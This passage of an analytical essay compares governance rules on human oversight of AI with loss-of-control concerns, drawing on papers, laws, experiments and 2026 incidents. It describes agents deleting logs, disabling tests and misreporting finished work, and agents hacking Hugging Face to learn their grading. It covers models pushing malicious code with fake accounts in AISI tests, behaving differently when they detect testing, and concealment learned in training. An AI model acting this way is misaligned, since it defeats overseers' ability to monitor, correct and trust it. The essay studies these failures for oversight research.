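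If control fails in these ways, rules about people and institutions are aimed at a large part of the problem. But Chin and colleagues' definition is very broad. It covers both an airline's mistaken discount and the end of human self-government, and a reader might wonder what is new about AI if people have been losing control all along. They answer that losing control at a low level needn't mean losing it higher up. The scheme also covers the engineer's agent, which damaged her sensing by deleting the logs. The scheme is therefore useful for finding where control fails, but it gives little help in deciding which failure to deal with first.

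Rules about single decisions would also do little against gradual disempowerment. Every refused loan applicant could have a human reviewer even as all the lenders in a country came to depend on the same few models. The older idea that best fits this problem is "human in command", under which people decide whether to use a system at all. Article 14 of the AI Act reduces this to an overseer's power not to use a system in a particular case.

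### What safety engineers know about supervision

Safety engineers have long thought of control in a similar way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies one of their methods to AI. Under this method, an aircraft or a chemical plant is safe as long as it stays within set limits, and a controller, either a person or software, is responsible for keeping it there. An accident therefore counts as a loss of control, even if every part worked as its designers intended.

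The engineer could have used this method before she started her agent. She would first name the loss she wants to prevent, such as faulty software reaching customers, and the hazard that could lead to it, an untested program marked as ready. Then she would draw the control structure, with herself as the controller, the agent as the process she controls, her commands as the means of acting on it, and the logs as her sensors. Next she would list which of her actions could be unsafe, such as approving the job while tests are switched off, or stopping the agent too late. Finally she would ask how each could happen, and would notice that the agent can edit the logs, which are her only sensor for monitoring it. She could fix that without a theory of the agent's goals.

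Research on human supervisors explains why a better sensor may not be enough. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reviews this research with examples from defence, including the American Patriot missile system, which has a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting targets that weren't there. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that training standards were missing, that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. Tsamados and colleagues add a vicious circle to the problems Bainbridge described. When an organisation sees its overseers intervene badly, it automates more, which leaves them even less practice.

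This research can also serve as evidence against human oversight. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that supervision becomes less adequate as AI systems grow more capable. Models process data faster than a person can follow, and their behaviour varies so much that an overseer may not know what an anomaly would look like. They propose "human-machine teaming" instead, in which people and AI systems share a picture of the task, report their limits to each other and change roles as conditions change. But such a team needs honest reports from both sides, and the engineer's agent reported its job as done. The hazard analysis has a similar gap. It leaves out alignment, and the paper acknowledges that its use for far more capable systems is an open question.

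Gaube and colleagues offer a partial reply in a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They treat oversight as one layer of safety that can't deal with every risk, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do this in three increasingly demanding ways. In a *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, they notice bad outputs and decide whether to overrule them. In *synergy*, they rely on the system when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone.

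A hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans could aim for all three, but only if it gives its senior radiologists time to audit diagnoses and a way to talk to colleagues on the ward. If tests show that the radiologists can't even take over safely, the hospital shouldn't count them as a safeguard. The same standard would be useful inside AI companies, since Google's and Meta's frameworks set no standard for the people who read their monitors' alerts. Those people would still depend on records that a capable model might alter.

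### Duties, names and records

Many writers on governance also value human control because it gives the law someone to hold responsible. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that when an AI system causes harm, proof that people met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage provides a clear basis for deciding who must answer for it. If people have given up control altogether, responsibility becomes so unclear that accountability breaks down.

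The older rules on trained overseers, logs and human review provide much of what such a proof requires. Research on corrigibility instead sets requirements for the machine, which nobody can fine or sue.

The newer concern about loss of control has since gained legal duties through California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, but it still mostly lacks remedies for individuals such as the engineer.

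However, legal duties may not cover important events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It finds that the Act's reporting duty has "key limitations" and that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. It also illustrates the risk of incidents going unreported with a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

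LawAI responds by urging regulators to interpret the Act according to its purpose, so that it covers such incidents. The Act also lets EU regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts. Interpreting the Act by its purpose is a reasonable answer to gaps in its wording, but a weaker one to the worry that some harms may be irreversible, because compensation and fines come after the harm. Legal duties can help prevent such harms only if they change what a company does beforehand, for instance by making it keep records that its own model can't edit.

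### Ordinary controls without solved alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most ambitious version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society, but over decades. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. Growing capabilities first give AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to align the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent it by limiting the power that capable systems get.

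They regard two familiar methods, relying on alignment and keeping a human in the loop, as opposite extremes. The first leaves safety decisions to the AI system, while the second requires a person to second-guess every one of them. That usually removes most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer starts approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer the many controls in between. The table applies some of these to the engineer's agent.

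| Control | Field it comes from | What it would mean for the engineer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Cybersecurity | The agent has no permission to edit logs or to use servers it doesn't need |
| Reversible actions | Human-computer interaction | The engineer can restore the tests and the deleted entries |
| Circuit breaker | System safety | The job stops automatically if the number of active tests falls |
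| Escalation | AI safety research | The agent refers risky changes to her before making them |

The first three would help whatever the agent's aims were, provided it couldn't get round them. The fourth depends on the agent's own conduct.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mainly because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. They point to driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise, which took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close. Their counterexample is social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and market forces did too little. An agent that deletes its logs may be closer to social media, since it removes the evidence of what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

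They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter, as measurements did for an asteroid that seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. One of their reasons is that organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They treat deception by models as an engineering problem, and say that AI can also help to detect it.

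The events of 2026 cast doubt on this reasoning. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked RubyGems to try to upload malicious software. All of these agents were being evaluated, which is when an organisation is supposed to discover such conduct safely. The attack on RubyGems also came before the one on Hugging Face, so whatever OpenAI did after the first did not prevent the second.

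Defenders of ordinary controls can answer that the test environments were badly built and that better ones would have contained the agents. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people in AI safety mostly see a crisis of alignment, which will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. They place their own view between those of the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. The incidents should raise one's estimate of a risk whose size was unknown, though they don't show that catastrophe is likely. They also show that a few months of ordinary engineering did not contain these agents.

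Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main position but made its conditions more explicit. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study how close such a discontinuity is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they list alignment as one of a broad set of defences. They still think AI agents can't do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in their first test. Also on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for automated research, based on what it expected of future models. It is therefore disputed whether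 the exception to their framework already applies.

A different objection is that AI's dangers are abnormal even if its economic effects are not. The journalist Derek Thompson discusses whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he thinks that new abilities emerge which even developers don't foresee, and that governments may need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market.

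They reply that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. They would work instead on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. Their reply is mostly about people who misuse AI, but it partly applies to escaped agents, which would also find a well-defended server harder to break into. They concede that American governments have been bad at the routine policymaking this requires.

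### Does talk of future loss of control distract?

Some defenders of the older concerns go further and argue that focusing on the newer one does harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are right, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power are "far more important" than catastrophic risks. People and organisations cause these harms by using AI for their own ends. Strict limits on who may build or release powerful models could make matters worse by leaving the technology to a few companies.

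Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it "a scandal" that ideas about superintelligence from 1990s science fiction still shape the debate. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human and obscures many important issues. One can accept this objection to the word and still worry about the incidents.

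Recent EU law seems to fit the claim that one concern displaced the other. The rules on the most capable models already apply while Article 14 doesn't, and discrimination is no longer on the code of practice's compulsory list. But late technical standards and the Act's definition of systemic risk help explain this. To show that it did, critics would need evidence that officials or funders moved money or staff between the two concerns.

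People who worry about loss of control, including Anderljung and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute in 2023, have also denied that anyone must choose between that concern and older ones. The newer concern has even led to some scrutiny of powerful companies. After the incidents of 2026, the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These replies answer the claim about attention better than the claim about company power. Narayanan and Kapoor see a real conflict over freely available models. They think such models spread power, while others fear they could put an uncontrollable system within anyone's reach. Narayanan and Kapoor see no conflict over transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support. In May 2026 they were still waiting for the US federal government to take concrete action on any of these.

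## The case that older rules on human oversight hide the danger

Critics of the older rules doubt that weak human oversight is better than none, because officials and customers who believe that someone is watching a system may not ask for stronger protection. On this point they disagree with writers who treat oversight as one imperfect layer of safety. The critics' main objection is that the governance meaning of control assumes a system may be wrong, biased or opaque, but will not act on information about its overseers. A scoring model gives an applicant the same score whether or not the loan officer opens her file, but an AI agent that can detect a review may behave differently once the review ends.

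### Why watching isn't enough

Manheim and Homewood make a broader case, which applies even to systems that hide nothing. They start from a 2017 review of research on boards of directors, which found that some authors used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Following that review, they define control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as watching what others do.

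For AI, they separate control from oversight by time and by level. Control takes place before or while a system acts and is part of running it. Examples are a rule that keeps the engineer's agent from changing the logs and a requirement that a person approve each deletion. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy, as when auditors read last month's logs or a board decides how much risk to accept. Much of what the AI Act calls oversight, including the stop button, is control in this sense.

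Oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control. Testers may attack an agent before its release to find its weaknesses, but if they discover that it deletes logs, they have prevented nothing until someone changes the agent or its permissions. An alarm may alert staff to unusual activity, but it is useless if they can't stop what set it off. Oversight without control is still useful in other ways. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers the next day, and the prospect of liability makes managers more careful. Manheim and Homewood nevertheless consider such methods insufficient to prevent loss of control, since some harms are irreversible.

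To control a system, people must either set limits in advance or judge on the spot what to allow. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to set its limits beforehand. The engineer can't set such limits for her agent, because its task is too open-ended for her to list everything it must not do. Watching it live wouldn't help much either, since even the developers of a complex program often can't foresee what a change to the code will do. Tests can check such changes, but her agent had switched the tests off.

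Manheim and Homewood think no existing method of control or oversight is enough when a system's surroundings change or nobody has limited what it may do. They find it far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier models robustly, and they think such models may create risks that nobody has thought to look for. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but doubt that control or oversight is a viable way to reduce the risk from many proposed autonomous ones.

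Manheim and Homewood also object that the AI Act takes the effectiveness of oversight for granted and leaves standards bodies to define it. If those bodies define it loosely, systems may be certified as supervised when they aren't. Manheim and Homewood want companies to document each supervision method they use: when it applies, which risks it covers, what people do, what conditions it needs, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They grade developers on five levels. At the lowest, teams neither define the risks nor measure whether their methods work, and any controls they have count as "safety-washing".

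Manheim is blunter in *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, a 2025 blog post about the paper. Manheim writes that developers who can't explain their oversight in detail have "a story" rather than oversight, and claims that meaningful oversight is absent even where it is possible. The paper supports the second claim less well, because it reviews literature and doesn't inspect companies. Manheim's evidence is mainly that companies don't explain what they do, but a company may supervise its systems well without publishing the details.

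### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, and staff review 5 percent of all actions at random. The chance that they review none of the harmful ones is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so they have about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. If they recognise 60 percent of the harmful actions they see, each harmful action has a 3 percent chance of being caught (0.05 × 0.6), and their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent.

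These are good odds of learning that something is wrong, but they offer little protection against the harm. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for such cases, the product of the coverage, detection and remediation rates. If the firm can repair 90 percent of the harm it catches, the result is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, which is one or two of the 50 harmful actions. If there were only one harmful action and nobody could reverse it, the firm would have a 3 percent chance of noticing it.

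Suppose the agent does harm only where no one looks. For example, staff might sample only its changes to the finished product, while it does the damage on a test server. The reviewers would have no chance of catching it, however many the firm hired and however well it trained them. Their report would list 500 reviews and no problems, just as it would for a harmless agent.

The chance of catching a harmful action is zero only if the agent can predict which actions people will check. If staff draw their sample afterwards from a complete record that the agent can't alter, the agent can't confine the harm to unchecked actions and would have to make harmful actions look harmless instead. If this cut the reviewers' recognition rate from 60 to 10 percent, their chance of catching at least one harmful action would fall to about 22 percent.

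Auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. Banks assume that a few employees steal, so they divide sensitive tasks between people and make unannounced checks. The claim that the governance tradition assumes honest subjects is therefore too broad. It is more accurate for rules on overseeing AI, which mostly treat the tired or untrained human as the weak point.

### The recruiter's five abilities

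The supermarket chain's recruiter would have five abilities under the AI Act. Suppose she uses them to supervise a hiring agent that treats applicants fairly only when it detects signs that it is being reviewed.

| Ability | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the agent | Mostly not. She sees only how it behaves under observation, and the provider's tests may have the same gap. |
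| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, but a warning not to trust the agent too much doesn't show her which results to doubt. |
| Interpret the output | Only if she can check it by other means. The agent's own explanation may be part of the problem. |
| Disregard or override the output | Yes, for every decision she sees. |
| Intervene or stop the agent | Yes, if the stop works from outside the agent. It can't undo what the agent has already done. |

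The recruiter can still formally override and stop the agent, but she loses much of the knowledge that would give her a reason to do so. If the agent can also interfere with attempts to stop it, as the robot in the off-switch game could, she may lose the power to stop it too.

Independent information would restore some of what she has lost. The chain could compare the agent's rejections with those of a second recruiter who never sees its rankings, or look for unusual patterns across thousands of applicants. Neither method relies on the agent's account of itself. But Article 14 doesn't specifically require either one, and a provider could plausibly claim to have enabled all five abilities without using them.

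### Aguirre's "control inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that better records and more reviewers would not be enough for systems far more capable than people. The institute published his paper *Control Inversion* on 13 November 2025. According to the paper's summary, a tool gives power to its owner, but increasingly autonomous AI will take power away, even from the company or country that builds it first.

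Aguirre's paper uses the phrase "meaningful human control", familiar from the weapons debate, and sets five requirements for it. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries for its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Roff and Moyes included accountability in their version, but none of Aguirre's requirements concerns who answers for the result. The institute that helped fund work on the phrase's governance meaning in 2016 has therefore published a version that is entirely about loss of control.

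*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) brings the two meanings closer together. It describes six failures through which military AI agents could erode meaningful human control, and links them to abilities such as planning, using tools and coordinating with other agents.

Aguirre gives three arguments that such control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable. First, people would be in conflict with a system faster and more strategic than they are, and would lose whatever constraints on it they began with. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than people that human control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition would push companies to delegate more and to neglect strong controls.

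The paper illustrates the second problem with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she spends one working day on a decision, her staff go through ten working weeks. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that well-meaning staff who can't wait for her would probably find ways to work around her and gradually take over her decisions. This is close to the passive form of loss of control, since nobody needs to deceive or defy her.

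The analogy is persuasive about approving individual decisions, but less so about control in general. Shareholders may meet only once a year and never see a company's daily work, yet they control it through standing rules, auditors and the power to replace managers. However, those auditors work as fast as the managers they check. A slow executive would need auditors as fast as her staff. Those auditors might have to be AI systems, which would raise the same question of control.

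Aguirre's conclusion also concerns superintelligence, so it doesn't show that a recruiter can't supervise a hiring agent. The paper leaves open a technical path to controlled superintelligence, through formally verified systems whose abilities grow gradually. This would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. In a later Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with liability and limits on access. So although he strongly doubts that humans can control superintelligence, he wants some of the older protections for less autonomous systems.

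### Faster than people can review

Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen made the argument from speed before today's AI agents existed. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), they recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that an apparent nuclear attack was a false alarm. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, while automated systems now take milliseconds. Leins and Kaspersen add that no single person can understand all the sensors, data and software in such a system, let alone intervene usefully.

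The problem gets worse as agents take more actions. At two minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 actions in the illustration would take 333 hours, or more than eight 40-hour weeks. Reviewing 5 percent would take almost 17 hours, so if the agent took its 10,000 actions in a single day, the firm would need two or three full-time reviewers for that agent just to achieve the modest results calculated above. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people.

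The best reply is that people can set a system's limits beforehand, so they don't have to keep pace with it. They can deny a hiring agent access to the payroll, or have it stop automatically after an unusual number of rejections. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such oversight is compatible with Article 14. If reacting to an agent's actions isn't effective enough, the Act's requirement of effective oversight would oblige providers to design for anticipatory oversight too. It is less clear who would have to carry it out, because the Act makes providers responsible for design and deployers for choosing the overseers.

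This reply works well for agents with narrow jobs. It is weaker for an agent that needs broad access to do its work, because someone must still foresee which uses of that access would be harmful. Automated monitors can keep up with such an agent, but someone must specify what they should detect. Manheim thinks nobody can yet list the possible failures of frontier models clearly enough for even a human observer to be sure of recognising one.

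### Choices made before the overseer arrives

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that human oversight usually means staff who watch a system while it runs. By the time the supermarket chain appoints its recruiter, the developer has already trained the model behind the hiring agent. If that training produced an agent that behaves differently when observed, the recruiter can at best discover this.

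*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies evasion of oversight as a risk of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks and, to discourage shortcuts, penalises it whenever reviewers notice one. The agent then earns more by taking shortcuts that reviewers miss, so training could favour concealment even though nobody asked for it.

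The same paper describes fully autonomous systems that change their own goals without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". But an agent can evade oversight without changing its goals. If its goal is a high score and reviewers lower the score, avoiding the reviewers serves that goal.

A strong reply is that governance can begin before deployment. Article 14 places design duties on the provider before the sale. Manheim and Homewood quote a draft of the EU's code of practice that would have had companies assess and potentially mitigate systemic risks "at the latest before starting a final training run". They count training against unacceptable outputs as a form of control, and they want developers to plan supervision from the start. On this view, the most important overseer works at the developer and has the authority to delay or change the training.

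The AI Act could also keep an unsuitable system off the market rather than create false confidence in it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If regulators agree, a provider couldn't make up for that drift by appointing a recruiter to oversee the agent.

These replies show that the older rules can apply to training, but they don't solve the technical problem of finding out how a model behaves when it detects no sign of testing. A responsible executive at the developer still needs a test that reveals this, and a law can require one even if nobody knows how to build a reliable version.

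### Meeting the weaker meaning and claiming the stronger

Suppose the seller of the engineer's agent advertises "human oversight at every step", but in practice an employee receives a summary of each finished job. A customer might reasonably take the phrase to mean that someone would notice and stop an agent that was getting out of control. The company has met a weak version of the governance meaning and received credit for preventing loss of control.

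Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, name this practice after "greenwashing", the use of flattering language about a product's environmental impact. They blame the loop metaphor for part of the confusion. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information, normally without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A company can therefore use the phrase for someone who is only kept informed, while its customers take it to mean that the person controls the machine.

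Legal rules can reward vague claims of human involvement. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn by the Commission, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company would have had a reason to say its system had a human in the loop without explaining what that person did. They also cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

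Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it was written to prevent oversight in name only. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to depend only on whether a human took part. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so having a person in the decision chain isn't enough to meet it. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, are similar. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

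This works well against the problem of reviewers who have no real power. It helps less when the system misleads a competent reviewer, because she can overturn every output she sees and would pass the Commission's test. The rules also cover only high-risk systems and won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The seller of the engineer's agent could keep advertising its human oversight, subject only to general rules such as those against misleading customers.

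The claim that such language makes people careless about loss of control is plausible but largely untested. Wilson and colleagues argue from definitions, laws and earlier research, and they propose surveys and workplace studies of what people "in the loop" actually do. To show false reassurance, researchers would have to go further and find, for example, that companies with a named overseer spent less on containing their agents, or that buyers asked for fewer tests once a seller had promised an overseer.

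## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Defenders and critics of the older rules agree on more than their arguments suggest. Both accept that a bored reviewer is a poor safeguard, and both would stop the engineer's agent from editing its own logs. They still disagree on three points, and there is evidence on each of them:

- *People or systems.* Does control fail mainly because of how people and organisations behave, or because of what the system does?
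- *Watching.* If a system can tell that someone is watching it, do the results still apply when nobody is?
- *Reach.* Can rules written for users and finished products affect what developers do during training?

### What experiments show about human supervisors

Bainbridge's 1983 warning about bored operators drew on vigilance studies, which had found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's job. A company automates a task because it expects the machine to do it better than a person, and then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it well.

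In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people cannot provide the intended oversight, and that the policies create a false sense of security.

The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists 12 assumptions about oversight that it describes as flawed. Some are about the machine, for example that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. Others are that the overseer knows what to do, is able to do it, has the authority to decide, and has "fitting intentions". None of the 12 is about a system that acts on information about its overseers, so even this critical list covers control only in the governance sense.

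One of the 12 is that people and machines work better together. Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT tested this in 2024 by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than the person alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall was clearest in tasks that involved making a decision. Explaining the system's output to people made no clear difference.

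In the pooled results, people and the system together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the system was better. This is a problem for oversight of increasingly capable systems, although average performance isn't the same as safety.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects 20 of them but also wrongly overrules 40 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises to 70. By the standard of the pooled experiments, she has made things worse. Now suppose that one of the errors she corrects would have cost €100,000, and that every other error, including each of her own, costs €1,000. Her review then reduces the total cost from €149,000 to €70,000. A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes can therefore still be worth having, provided she recognises the few that would do the most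 damage.

An experiment that the EU's Joint Research Centre published in 2025 comes closest to the loan officer's and the recruiter's work. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. Human oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the discriminatory system. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness and asked for guidance on when to overrule the system.

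Together these studies suggest that, for supervision to work, the reviewer has to be better than the system at the part of the task she checks, and her employer has to tell her when to overrule it. The data protection supervisor's paper adds that reviewers need enough time, which the Israeli officers who described twenty-second approvals did not have. It also recommends audits, sample checks, feedback from the people affected, and "institutionalised distrust", which means not taking the overseers' own reliability for granted.

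These studies mainly examine people who receive a machine's output and then decide what to do with it. Someone who supervises an agent has far more to check and often depends on the agent's own records, so she is unlikely to do better. The experiments did not test this, however.

### An incident with two causes

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network built for the test. AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no evidence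 of real-world harm.

People contributed a good deal to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard for its cyber tests at the time, and that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. The instructions also mistakenly declared the intended route off limits, which made it very difficult or impossible to succeed within the rules, according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the model used a connection its testers had left open, so it did not break out of anything. The Institute said the incident "should be interpreted with caution and nuance", as The Record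 reported.

People also prevented the damage. According to the Institute's statement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), an outside developer examined other code that the model had uploaded and warned that it was malicious, and a human maintainer refused the change. The maintainer had three advantages over the engineer who supervises her agent: the maintainer could read the code itself instead of the agent's report on it, had no stake in whether the agent finished its task, and could keep the code out simply by not approving it. The Institute was slower to react, as its security team noticed unusual traffic only on 28 July, and the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The team then contained the incident within about an hour.

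So far this supports those who blame people and organisations. But the models behaved very differently under similar arrangements. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, while the other six models together did so in 1 of 79. The comparison isn't exact because instructions varied between runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from the Institute. They gave eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model had held back.

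| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
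| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead, and the two later OpenAI models in the table did go ahead more often. The rate among Anthropic's models has trended downwards since Mythos 5.

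### Facts, orders and timing

If the system's conduct causes the failure, an overseer will want to know whether she can correct that conduct by giving the system information. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the July incident without internet access. During a long task, an agent's software regularly summarizes the agent's earlier work, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions.

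After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

For anyone supervising an agent, a direct order therefore worked much better than accurate information. It still failed in 12 percent of cases, which is too often for an agent that can damage other people's systems. The findings are also a reason not to rely on interviews with a model, because what a model says can differ from what it does. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed a similar gap, and only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked whether the maintainer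 was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own replays. When replays started from an early point in the task, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the record made clear that the developers it was dealing with were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" explains why it rarely stopped.

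The timing suggests that a review before an agent starts a risky course of action is more useful than a warning halfway through. This fits both the older preference for approving a decision before it takes effect and Manheim and Homewood's view that control has to operate before or during an action.

The evidence on whether people or systems are the main cause depends on the kind of system being supervised. For tools that only give advice, it strongly supports those who blame people and organisations, since overseers failed to correct systems that hid nothing from them. For agents, it supports, less strongly, those who point to the system's conduct. Eight models' rates in the same 100 scenarios ranged from 0 to 60 percent, and differences in supervision cannot explain that range. But the most serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests, where the task is to attack something, and Järviniemi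 and colleagues have no evidence on how far their findings apply elsewhere.

An experiment that varied both the agent and the conditions of supervision would do much to settle the matter. Researchers could give several agents the same office work and have two groups of people supervise each one. One group would have independent records, enough time and clear rules on when to intervene, while the other would work under ordinary conditions. If good conditions let supervisors stop nearly all the harm whichever agent they had, the defenders of the older rules would be right about agents as well, but if harm depended mostly on the agent, their critics would be right.

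### When a system can tell it is being tested

The table of eight models is less conclusive because some of them did not take the challenges at face value, and such suspicion can distort a test in either direction.

The test exaggerates the danger if a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated and does things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were made up, so its rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10 percent.

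If a model instead behaves well because it recognises a test of its alignment, the danger looks smaller than it is. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs. Such mentions were much more common in the newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked.

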